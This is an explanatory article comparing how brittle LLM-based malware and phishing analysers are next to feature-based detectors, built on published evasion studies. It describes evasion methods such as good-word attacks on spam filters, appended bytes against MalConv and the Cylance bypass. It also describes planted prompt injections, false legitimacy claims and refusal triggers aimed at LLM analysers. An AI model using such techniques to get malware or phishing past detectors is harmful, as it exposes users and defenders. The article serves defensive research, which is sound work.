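# Are language-model security analysers more or less brittle than feature-based detectors?

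## What are the two kinds of detector, and what does brittle mean?

Malware detection, spam filtering and phishing detection are classification problems. A program decides whether a file, email or web page is harmful, usually before anyone has opened it. There are too many for people to check most of them. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025, according to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection.

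A feature-based detector turns each sample into a fixed list of measurements and scores the list. Researchers were already building such classifiers for Windows programs in 2001. A language-model analyser gives the sample, or evidence extracted from it, to a large language model and takes a verdict from the reply. Security researchers call both brittle, though often for different reasons, and they use the word for at least four kinds of failure. Telling these apart requires following a file through each kind of detector.

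### One file, two routes

*Semantic Preprocessing for LLM-based Malware Analysis* (Marais, Quertier and Barrué, 2025) describes a variant of WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). The variant is a 32-bit Windows program of 3,514 kilobytes. Its header gives a compilation date in November 2010, more than six years before WannaCry spread, but the file's author can write anything into that field. The file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look, is 7.995 out of a maximum of 8, which usually means the content is compressed or encrypted.

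A feature-based detector works from measurements like these. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is a widely used public recipe for taking them, which Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) revised in *EMBER2024*. The revised recipe turns any Windows program into 2,568 numbers. Some are simple measurements, such as file size and entropy, and another 256 record how often each byte value occurs. Because a program can import any number of Windows functions, the 2018 version uses a hash function to assign each function name to one of 1,024 slots, which always produces 1,024 numbers. The classifier receives these numbers instead of the names.

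A trained model maps this list, the feature vector $x$, to a score. Anderson and Roth used gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about single measurements, and training adds trees one at a time to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. With $T$ trees the score is

$$s(x)=\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)\right),$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the value that tree $t$ gives to the file and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The detector flags the file when $s(x)\ge\tau$, and the operator chooses the threshold $\tau$. For the 2018 model, a threshold of 0.871 caught about 93% of the malware while flagging fewer than 0.1% of harmless files. A looser threshold, at 1% of harmless files, caught over 98%. Those malicious files were easy ones, since Anderson and Roth kept only files that more than 40 antivirus vendors had already reported.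 On newer files, from the twelve weeks after its training data ended, Joyce and colleagues' model caught 94.48% at the 1% setting.

The malware's author chose every byte that went into the feature vector, including the section names, text strings and any harmless padding, but the classifier receives all of it as numbers. A sentence hidden in the file can only raise the string count or shift the byte histogram. Similarly, a naive Bayes spam filter adds up a learned weight for each word in an email.

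The second route begins with an evidence builder, a program that extracts strings, imports, metadata or page text for the model to read. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALIBI* that feeding the model a full-sized program as raw bytes would exceed its input limit. For the WannaCry file, Marais and colleagues' builder produces a structured, human-readable report that lists the file's sections and their permissions, the imported functions grouped by library, signs of packing (compression that hides code from inspection), and matching entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Their system feeds the report to small language models that sort malware into eight types, but analysers that ask the model for a verdict use similar evidence.

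Choi (2026) sets out the remaining steps in *MARS*, a test system for malware triage. The builder removes duplicates and caps the number of items of each type. The prompt then marks text taken from the file as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it or treat one suspicious function as proof. The model replies with one of four labels (benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown), a confidence value and a short justification. *MARS* applies no threshold to this output, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms can reword the prompt or change what happens to "suspicious" files.

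The justification is a large part of the appeal, but Choi cautions that a plausible justification may not reflect how the model reached the label. He also tried a more transparent method, in which the model lists separate claims about the file and a fixed formula adds up their weights, so every point in the score can be traced to a claim. Asking for the label directly was still more accurate for all six models he tested, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

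A language-model analyser receives the attacker's strings, section names and version details in the same input as the operator's instructions, and the markers separating the two are also text that the model must interpret. A phishing page gives the attacker even more room. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) point out in *Clouding the Mirror* that the attacker controls the HTML, the images and often the web address, and that a model reads parts of the page that visitors never notice.

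### Four failures under one name

The oldest complaint is that a detector's verdict can flip after a change that has no bearing on whether the program is malicious. Packing or encrypting a program changes most of its static measurements (those taken without running it) but not its behaviour, which is why Saul and colleagues describe such features as "often brittle". Evasion means making such a change on purpose, so that a malicious sample still works but the detector no longer flags it.

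Detectors also lose accuracy without anyone attacking them in particular, as new malware or spam departs from the training data. This is called concept drift. Saul and colleagues trained a static classifier on samples from September 2019 and tested it month by month. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. Over a shorter span of twelve weeks, Joyce and colleagues found little loss except on malware families absent from the training data, where the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) dropped from about 0.997 to 0.899. Some of that drop occurred because malicious files made up half of the ordinary test but under 1% of the new-family test, and the measure falls as they become rarer.

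Planted text, unlike an irrelevant change, works through its meaning. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in the material a model reads, and the model acts on it as an instruction. A false legitimacy claim instead describes the malicious sample as harmless. Extra innocent words can also change a naive Bayes filter's verdict, but the filter only adds up their weights, so that case belongs with the irrelevant changes. A single modification can cause both kinds of failure. Choi and colleagues added a false legitimacy claim to malicious Windows programs without changing what the programs do. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claim for most of the files it had earlier called malicious. Windows Defender, which does not interpret the text, missed 10 of the 39 files it had previously detected, probably because the added bytes disturbed the patterns it matches.

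A language-model analyser sometimes returns no usable verdict because the model refuses, a content filter blocks the reply, or the reply is in a format that the next program cannot parse. An attacker can try to cause this with a refusal trigger, which is text planted to make the model's safety rules stop the analysis, but it also happens without one. When Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro reports on 500 malicious files, the provider's filter blocked three of the replies as prohibited content. Feature-based detectors are less prone to this problem. If a Windows program is too malformed to parse, the revised EMBER recipe still fills in the measurements that need no parsing, and the classifier still returns a score.

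### How the rates work

The false positive rate is the share of harmless samples that a detector flags. Even a small rate matters, because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones. In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Pro caught 96.2% of the malware with a false positive rate of 8.8%. At those rates, if 1,000 of 100,000 files were malicious, it would catch 962 of them and raise 8,712 false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise 99.

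The attack success rate is the share of attacked samples that the detector fails to flag. A detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the figure means little without the false positive rate. Koide and colleagues built a defence that cut the attack success rate against Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, from 64.7% to 36.7%, while the model's false positive rate on ordinary websites rose from 6.5% to 25.2%.

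The attack success rate can change a lot depending on two choices about how to count it. For example, an analyser might flag 80 of 100 malicious samples before any attack and miss 20. The attacker then modifies all 100. Of the 80 flagged samples, the analyser still flags 50, labels 20 harmless and refuses to answer on 10. It still misses the other 20.

| Samples in the denominator | Refusals count as successes | Refusals count as failures |
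|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 of 100 = 50% | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| Only the 80 flagged before the attack | 30 of 80 = 37.5% | 20 of 80 = 25% |

The same experiment gives attack success rates from 25% to 50%, depending on the row and column used. Under the first row's rule, an attacker who changed nothing would already have a success rate of 20%. The second row measures only what the attack added, while the first is closer to what gets past the detector in practice. The choice of column depends on what the pipeline does with a file that has no verdict. If the pipeline lets the file through, the attack has succeeded, but if a human analyst reviews it, the attack has mostly just taken up the analyst's time.

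Koide and colleagues count every refusal and malformed reply as a successful attack because, they argue, it breaks an automated pipeline. They checked beforehand that each model flagged all the unaltered pages. Choi and colleagues kept only the 35 of their 50 Windows samples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had called malicious before the attack. They reported a strict rate, which counts only samples that end up labelled benign, and a soft rate, which counts any downgrade, including to "unknown", which they treat as an abstention. The same GPT-5.5 Pro replies gave a strict rate of 0% and a soft rate of 71.4%. Choi and colleagues used Gemini's 35 samples as the denominator for every model, so the soft rate for GPT-5.5 Pro may include files that it had never called malicious.

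In chatbot research, the attacker wants the model to answer a harmful request, so a refusal means that the attack failed, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) scores it that way. An attacker facing a detector may welcome a refusal, so readers used to chatbot research have to reverse how they interpret refusals in these figures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that even within chatbot research, many comparisons of attack success rates fail because the studies define success differently or measure it badly.

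### What the attacker knows

A rate also depends on how much the attacker knew. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three levels of knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, and serves as the worst case for testing. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit samples and see the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST notes that they are commonly assumed to know the feature representation, which is realistic for a detector built on a public feature set such as EMBER.

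A black-box attacker with query access can adjust a sample and try again. Saul and colleagues cite earlier work which found that malware developers often do this, submitting early versions to public scanning services and modifying them until no product raises an alarm. An attacker without query access has to guess once. Choi and colleagues' experiment is close to that condition because they fixed the planted text in advance and allowed one submission per sample, although their threat model lets the attacker see the analyser's output. A low success rate from a single blind attempt is weaker evidence of robustness than a low success rate after thousands of queries.

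### The claim and the counter-claim

The case for language models starts from the first two failures. A feature-based detector learns which measurements tend to accompany malicious samples, and an attacker can change those measurements while the sample stays malicious. A phishing page, however its code is arranged, still has to imitate a brand and ask for a password. Koide and colleagues describe the hope that a model given the address, the code and the screenshot together can infer the page's intent, and so catch pages unlike any seen before. *Malaika* (2026), a paper on a system for explaining malware behaviour, cites work in which language models reasoning over code held up better under drift. Saul and colleagues report that their Trident system kept an F1 score of 0.975 over the year in which the static classifier fell to 0.91. But Trident takes a majority vote among a conventional classifier,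 detection rules written by a language model, and a language model's own reading of reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a sample and records its behaviour. Part of its stability may come from the behavioural records, which are harder to fake than a file header whether or not a language model analyses them.

The counter-claim is that the same abilities create new weaknesses. A language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so text inside a sample can compete with the operator's prompt. Because the model can interpret evidence in context, an attacker may try to supply a false context for suspicious evidence instead of hiding it. The model also replies in free text, so even when it recognises a threat, its answer may be missing or in a form that the next program cannot use.

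Both positions could be right about the same model. It could give the same verdict after any amount of repacking and still change that verdict because of a single planted sentence, so testing the claim provides little evidence about the counter-claim.

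## Why do small changes defeat feature-based detectors?

A simple spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and flags the message if the total is zero or higher. If a message scores 4.0, its sender can get it through by adding nine innocent words that each contribute −0.5, which lowers the score to −0.5. The suspicious words are all still there with the same weights, but the added words outweigh them.

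In a naive Bayes filter, the weights come from counting how often each word occurs in known spam and in legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score as

$$S=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})},$$

where $X_i$ is one feature of the message, such as the presence of a particular word. At −0.5, a word is about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, which is weak evidence. A score of 4.0 means odds of about 55 to 1 that the message is spam. Nine weak clues can overturn those odds because the formula treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for ordinary mail, whose writers don't choose words for their effect on a filter, but here one person chose all nine for that purpose.

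### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of that month. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum-entropy filter. Both add up weights, but maximum-entropy training adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it took to get half of the previously blocked spam past each filter.

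| Attacker's query access | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 queries | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 queries | 29 | 9 |

An attacker who can't query the filter has to guess which words it associates with legitimate mail. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already been adding them to their mail. Very common English words helped, but it usually took more than 1,000 of them. The figures in the first row come from better guesses, made with whichever public text collection worked best against each filter. A real attacker wouldn't know which collection to use, and the best one against naive Bayes was the worst against maximum entropy.

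On ordinary mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But it was much easier to defeat with queries, because it relied heavily on a few words. On a scale where −1 is enough to release half of the blocked spam, its strongest indicator of legitimate mail scored −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

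Both filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail, far more than a mail provider would accept, although some of those apparent errors came from users mislabelling their messages. Lowd and Meek briefly tested a 5% rate and found the filters more vulnerable. This makes sense because flagging less mail moves the threshold closer to the spam that is still blocked.

Retraining worked as a defence. When up to 100 words were added to each message from a list of 1,000, found by the method that needed fewer queries, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam than before and maximum entropy blocked almost none. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on data that included 5,000 newer messages, in which they had altered the spam in the same way. Both filters recovered to about their original blocking rates. But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters against the same word lists, without letting the spammer look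 for new words. They assume, and hope, that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### Changing a program without breaking it

Malware is harder to disguise than a spam email in one way, because changing the wrong byte may stop a program from running, while an email survives extra words. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) draws on a 2020 paper by Pierazzi and colleagues to separate the problem space, which contains actual files, from the feature space, which contains lists of measurements. An attacker might find measurements that a detector would pass and still have no working program that produces them, because feature extraction generally can't be reversed. But attacks on malware detectors are easier in another way, because the change doesn't have to be small. Someone who alters a photograph to fool an image classifier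 usually wants it to look the same to a person, whereas victims don't inspect a program's bytes. A change to malware counts as minor if the program still does what it did before, even if the file doubles in size.

The safest change is therefore to add content that the program never executes. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 200 malicious Windows files against MalConv, a neural network that learns what to look for in a file's raw bytes. MalConv isn't strictly a feature-based detector, since nobody chose its measurements, but it was still vulnerable. The attack used full knowledge of the network to choose which bytes to append. Adding 10,000 bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, let 60% of the files evade detection. Random bytes had little effect, so extra length alone doesn't explain the result.

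The 60% figure may overstate how easy MalConv is to evade. Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained their copy on only 13,195 files, which they acknowledge may have made evasion easier. It caught only about 85% of malware on average before any attack, so the figure may include some files it would have missed anyway. But they attacked the network through bytes at the end of files, which affect its score much less than bytes near the start. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) traced MalConv's scores back to the bytes that produced them. The network had given weight to locations in Windows files that are known to be useless for telling malware from harmless programs, and changing a few bytes was usually enough to evade it.

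Classifiers with hand-designed features have a related problem because adding content to a file can change their measurements. If a byte value makes up 4% of a file and the attacker doubles the file's size using other bytes, that value's share falls to 2%, even though all the original bytes are still present. Added content can shift many of a boosted-tree model's measurements at once, although the model doesn't have one fixed weight per measurement as the spam filter does.

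Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, attacked both MalConv and a boosted-tree detector that used 2,381 EMBER features, without needing to know how either worked. They added content from harmless programs to malware, in places where it would never execute. They used the detectors' replies to lower the malware's score while limiting the added size, because a bloated file can itself look suspicious. A few queries were enough, even when the detector returned only a verdict without a score. The altered files also got past more than 12 commercial antivirus engines on average, although the team had not tuned them against those products.

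In 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, found that malware could get past CylancePROTECT, a machine-learning antivirus product, if it carried text strings from a popular video game. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's claim that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, put the reported rate at about 85% and said Cylance's internal testing found 50%. Each company had a reason to prefer its own number. CERT/CC pointed out that the attack would take little effort at either rate, since the attacker didn't have to rewrite the malware.

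According to SC Media, the bypass worked because Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. This is like giving a few words a very large negative weight in the spam filter. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal".

### Losing accuracy without an attacker

A naive Bayes weight reflects how common a word was in the training mail, so it goes out of date as mail changes. The random dictionary words in Lowd and Meek's test are probably an example. They may once have looked innocent, but by 2004 so many spammers had used them that they had become a sign of spam.

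Measuring concept drift requires training on older samples and testing on newer ones. If a tester shuffles all the samples and splits them at random, the detector trains on mail from the same period, and often the same campaigns, as the test mail. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, ran both kinds of test on filters trained on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014. Their best filter, a small neural network, had an F1 score of 99.49% on other mail from the same period and 84.39% on phishing from 2015 to 2024.

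The drop in F1 seems to come more from changes in harmless mail than from ten years of progress by phishers. The share of phishing emails the filter caught fell from 99.38% to 93.12%, but its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell much further, from 99.62% to 77.16%. These figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 0.1% to about 5.5%, which accounts for most of the drop in F1. All the harmless mail came from one company, Enron, and the newer batch dated from 2001 and 2002, directly after the batch used in training. About a year of change in one company's mail therefore hurt the filter more than a decade of change in phishing. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, so its mail may have been unusual by then.

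Time may not explain some of the missed phishing either, because the newer phishing included 1,564 emails from a collection that Kulal and colleagues had not used in training. The experiment shows how much a random split can overstate a filter's performance, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly phishing changes. The month-by-month malware test by Saul and colleagues, which also showed a decline, covers a shorter period and doesn't depend on a single company's email.

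Retraining helps with both drift and added words, but it needs fresh, correctly labelled samples. A provider may have plenty for ordinary spam but very few for a new malware family.

### Additions chosen by a language model

In the experiments so far, attackers have used queries, knowledge of the detector, or lucky guesses to find out what to add. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025), in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, replaced these with a pair of language models in a system called LAMLAD. The detectors used Drebin features, a public set of yes-or-no facts about an Android app, such as which permissions it requests and which system functions it calls. One model proposed a feature to add and the other judged whether the app still looked malicious, and they repeated this until the second model classified it as benign. Both could look up Android documentation.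 LAMLAD had access to the feature set but did not query the detector under attack while changing the app. It never removed the app's original features, since that might have broken the malware.

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tested three detectors on a balanced collection of 40,000 apps: a linear model that adds up weights like the spam filter, a set of 3,000 boosted trees, and a neural network. Before the attack, each caught about 97% of the malware, with false positive rates between 2.07% and 3.40%. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles and at most ten attempts per app, the attack succeeded on 97.10%, 96.68% and 97.52%, respectively, of the apps each detector had flagged beforehand. The weakest pairing, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, still succeeded on 86% to 91% of those apps. The four pairings averaged between 2.6 and 4.4 attempts per app.

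Differences between the three detectors barely mattered, presumably because they all used the same features. Nearly all of these samples had also fooled a language model, since the search stopped only when the judging model accepted them. However, that model read a list of features, not the app's code.

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam changed lists of app features and gave them to the detectors without rebuilding the apps. Many of the changes are probably feasible, since a developer can often request an extra permission without breaking anything. But they did not check that each altered list matched an app that would install and run, so the attack's real success rate could be lower.

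They then tried adversarial training, adding 200 attacked apps, correctly labelled as malicious, to the original training set of about 32,000. This reduced the attack success rate by 40% to 48% for the boosted trees, and by an average of 33% for the neural network and 31% for the linear model. About half of the attacks still worked against the trees, and more than 60% against the other two. That is a large improvement for so few examples, but LAMLAD did not adapt to the retrained detectors, and an attacker who did might regain some of the lost success. The comparison covers only attack success, so the retrained detectors may also have raised more false alarms.

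### Measurements that an attacker can only raise

Gimenez and colleagues reply that the problem lies largely in the features. If the spam filter could not give any word a negative weight, adding innocent words could never lower the score. But the filter would also lose a lot of useful evidence. A colleague's long, friendly message that mentions a bank and a password would score at least as high as a phishing email containing only those words.

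A detector whose score can never fall when its measurements rise is called monotone. For malware this protects against evasion only if the attacker's changes can't reduce the measurements themselves. Gimenez and colleagues write $P\preceq_M P'$ when an attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ using a given set of changes $M$. If $\phi$ is the step that takes the measurements and $f$ is the scoring model, the detector is safe when

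$$P\preceq_M P'\;\Rightarrow\;\phi(P)\le\phi(P')\;\Rightarrow\;f(\phi(P))\le f(\phi(P')).$$

EMBER's byte shares break the first step, as the fall from 4% to 2% shows. A count, such as the number of imported functions, is much harder to reduce without the program's source code. With this in mind, Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features by hand, whereas EMBER has thousands.

They trained several classifiers on each set of features and tested them on malware families that were not in the training data. For each classifier, they ran eight published attacks on 200 malicious files it had correctly flagged, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. A file counted as robust only if all eight attacks failed, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the percentage of robust files. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher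 than a random harmless one, and is 50% for guessing.

| Classifier | AUC, EMBER features | Robust, EMBER features | AUC, 40 chosen features | Robust, 40 chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
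| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |

The k-nearest-neighbours model labels a file according to the training files most similar to it. With EMBER features, at least one attack succeeded on every file. With the hand-picked features, attacks succeeded on only 13 of the 200 files, but AUC was about five points lower. Both versions used the same type of classifier, so the features explain the difference.

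Monotone models on the chosen features stopped every attack, as the theory predicts, but they were less accurate. The AUC of the boosted trees fell to 76.2%, which would make them very hard to use where false alarms have to stay near 0.1%. On EMBER features, monotone models were no safer than the others, because the attacks could still reduce the measurements. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the ordinary random forest on the 40 features, which kept an AUC of 94.6% and was robust on 98.5% of files. The forest has no robustness guarantee, though. It withstood eight particular attacks of a minute each, and a more patient attacker might do better.

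The guarantee for the monotone models covers only the changes in $M$. Gimenez and colleagues assume an attacker without the malware's source code, which is plausible for someone who rents malware as a service. But malware developers have the source code and could remove imported functions or restructure the program.

Choosing features by hand takes expert knowledge, so Gimenez and colleagues also tried to automate it with 1,033 examples of attacked malware. Their simplest method discards every EMBER feature that any of the attacks had reduced. A random forest trained on the remaining features was robust on all 200 files. Its AUC was 95.2%, one point below that of the same model trained on all the features. The method discarded the byte and string measurements as fragile, and the attacks on MalConv and Cylance exploited this kind of evidence.

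A second method, ERDALT, is designed to keep some of the information in fragile features by combining them. If an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent one, the count of each function changes, but their total stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from the attacked examples and passes them to a monotone neural network. It reached 96.0% robustness and an AUC of 93.0%, compared with 82.0% and 91.6% for an ordinary network on EMBER features. ERDALT's robustness proof assumes that each type of change always shifts the features by the same amount, and that training covered all these shifts. Adding content changes byte shares by an amount that depends on the file, so the first assumption doesn't hold for some of EMBER's features. Gimenez and colleagues call the method empirically robust and do not claim that it is certified.

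Adversarial training on the same 1,033 examples stopped about 95% of attacks with no loss of AUC, a far better result than Lan and Nait-Abdesselam's. One likely reason is that the eight attacks came from a single software package and changed files in fairly regular ways, while LAMLAD could draw on a very large set of Android features. Gimenez and colleagues also had five times as many attacked examples. Adversarial training seems to work well when future attacks resemble those in the training data, which is hard to guarantee against an attacker who is trying something different.

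### Correcting the text before scoring it

An attacker can also misspell a suspicious word in a phishing email so that a person still understands it but the filter no longer recognises it or includes its weight in the score. Kulal and colleagues tried to reverse this with text normalisation, which corrects spelling and separates joined words before the email is filtered. They ran four misspelling attacks on 498 phishing emails, with full access to the filter, and counted only emails that the filter had flagged beforehand.

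One of the attacks got 423 of 438 emails past a logistic-regression filter, which is another model that adds up weights. Basic cleaning, such as removing punctuation and common words, recovered only 67 of them, leaving an overall attack success rate of about 81%. Against a version of the filter trained on normalised text, the same attack worked on 431 of 443 emails, but normalising the altered emails and scoring them again recovered 406, which reduced the success rate to about 6%. An attack that altered more than half of the words was harder to undo, and normalisation recovered 56% of the emails that had evaded the same filter.

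These figures are optimistic because normalisation came after the attack had finished. Kulal and colleagues' attacker tried to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the spelling correction could look for changes that survive it, but the experiment doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

Normalisation also made some filters worse. A random forest trained with it flagged 63% of the unaltered phishing emails in the sample, compared with 84% for one trained without it. Even the neural network that did best on older mail had a lower F1 score on the newer mail with normalisation (84.39%) than without it (86.64%). Normalisation has no effect on Lowd and Meek's attack, because it leaves correctly spelled innocent words unchanged.

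## Do language models withstand the changes that defeat feature-based detectors?

Kulal and colleagues corrected misspelled words before their filters scored an email. A language model may not need this step, because its training text contained many misspellings and the rest of the sentence usually shows which word the writer meant. For the same reasons, it should still recognise a reworded request for a password. Published tests support these expectations fairly well for short messages and much less well for program code.

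### Misspelled text messages

Salman and Basta (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, tested six language models on SMS spam. Their collection held 67,018 messages from 2012 to 2023, and they set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 harmless messages for testing. They first tested all six models zero-shot, with a description of the task but no examples. They then fine-tuned three of the models by continuing their training on the remaining labelled messages.

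The attack test used 300 spam messages altered in nine ways. Six of the changes were visible, such as an extra space inside a word, a misspelling or a substituted word. The other three used invisible, look-alike or reordered characters, which leave a message looking normal to a person. The visible changes affected only common spam words, not web addresses or phone numbers.

| Model | Harmless messages flagged, full test set | Unaltered spam caught | Spam caught under the most damaging attack |
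|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.20% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek, zero-shot | 0.80% | 89.3% | 81.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B, zero-shot | 16.82% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 36.56% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, zero-shot | 47.57% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 52.56% | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| Mixtral 8×7B, fine-tuned | 0.96% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 1.54% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
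| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 0.04% | 97.2% | 96.9% |

Only DeepSeek's detection rate fell much, by almost eight percentage points with invisible characters and about three with reordered ones. No attack lowered any other model's rate by more than two points, and most attacks raised the share of spam caught, probably because odd spelling and spacing are themselves signs of spam. The last two columns count all 300 messages, so the attack success rate includes spam that the model missed before anyone altered it. Salman and Basta do not say how they scored a refusal.

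Part of this apparent robustness comes from models that flag far too many messages. Four of the six zero-shot models flagged between 17% and 53% of harmless messages. GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models are better evidence of robustness because they withstood the changes while raising few false alarms.

Salman and Basta describe the 300 messages as a random draw from the test set, but Llama 2 13B caught 94.9% of them and only 52.43% of the spam in the full set. GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the 300 and 85.69% of the spam in the full set. Chance can't produce gaps that large in a sample of 300, so the sample or the prompt must have differed. The false positive rates in the table may therefore not apply to the attack test.

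In other experiments, Llama 2 13B's accuracy ranged from 44.65% to 85.67% depending on which example messages the prompt contained, while GPT-4's ranged from 87.40% to 97.60%. Feature-based detectors don't have this problem because they don't use prompts.

Salman and Basta contrast their results with those of conventional classifiers, whose accuracy fell by more than 40% under the same kinds of change in a separate 2024 study. They did not run those classifiers on the 300 messages, so this is not a controlled comparison. They also cite a third study, in which invisible and look-alike characters reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, by only 14%.

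More seriously, the attacks on the language models were probably weaker. The attack that got nearly every email past Kulal and colleagues' logistic-regression filter chose each misspelling by checking its effect on the classifier. It took about 76 queries per email and changed about 30% of the words. Another of their attacks, limited to about 6% of the words, beat the same filter on only 35 of 438 emails. A word-weight filter can therefore look nearly defenceless or fairly robust, depending on what the attacker is allowed to change. Salman and Basta's attacker seems not to have searched for effective changes, since a search that kept only changes that helped spam get through would hardly have raised the share caught. GPT-4's result shows that it can read ordinary misspellings, but is little evidence of how it would handle misspellings chosen because they fool it.

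### Reworded and translated email

A paraphrase changes far more of the text than a misspelling does. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) took 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all flagged, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business English while keeping their meaning and requests. After discarding refusals and corrupted text, the team had 189 usable emails.

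Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of the rewritten emails (12.7%), GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%) and Grok-3 missed none. Hasan and colleagues excluded replies without an extractable label, so a refusal to classify would count as neither a miss nor a detection. Their baseline prompt told the models to look for grammatical errors and a lack of professional structure, both of which this kind of rewriting removes. The models still caught most of the emails, which suggests that they relied on something else, such as what the email asked the reader to do.

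The three models' false alarms complicate the ranking. On 170 legitimate English emails, Grok-3 flagged 24.1%, GPT-4o 10.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 just 2.4%. The models that flagged more legitimate emails missed fewer rewritten phishing emails, so Grok-3's perfect score may only reflect a tendency to label emails as phishing. The figures are also somewhat noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one of the 189 original emails, although the team had picked them because every model caught them, so its verdict on that email apparently changed between runs.

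Translation mostly affected how the models classified harmless mail. When Hasan and colleagues translated emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate rose from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%. GPT-4o's rose from 10.0% to 13.7% and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. Each language had only nine phishing emails, too few to show whether translation helps an attacker. But an analyser tuned on English mail could be far less usable in an office that writes in Hindi.

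Hasan and colleagues did not test a feature-based detector, and their attacker had only one attempt per email and could not see the verdict. A fair comparison would test both kinds of detector on the same altered emails. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) came closest to this in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*. They trained a logistic-regression filter on word frequencies and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model that reads words in context, on emails from the same collection. They then tested both on 275 emails from a 2023 set, which other researchers had altered by changing words and characters.

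| | Word-frequency filter | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test emails | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| Accuracy, altered emails | 64.00% | 63.64% |
| Altered phishing missed | 21 of 163 (12.9%) | 15 of 163 (9.2%) |
| Altered harmless emails flagged | 78 of 112 (69.6%) | 85 of 112 (75.9%) |

The filter and DistilBERT differed in accuracy on the altered emails by a single email. Ahmed and Pourmoafi found that the filter relied on obvious words such as "click" and "account". DistilBERT drew on names and words whose meaning depends on context, but this did not make it more robust here.

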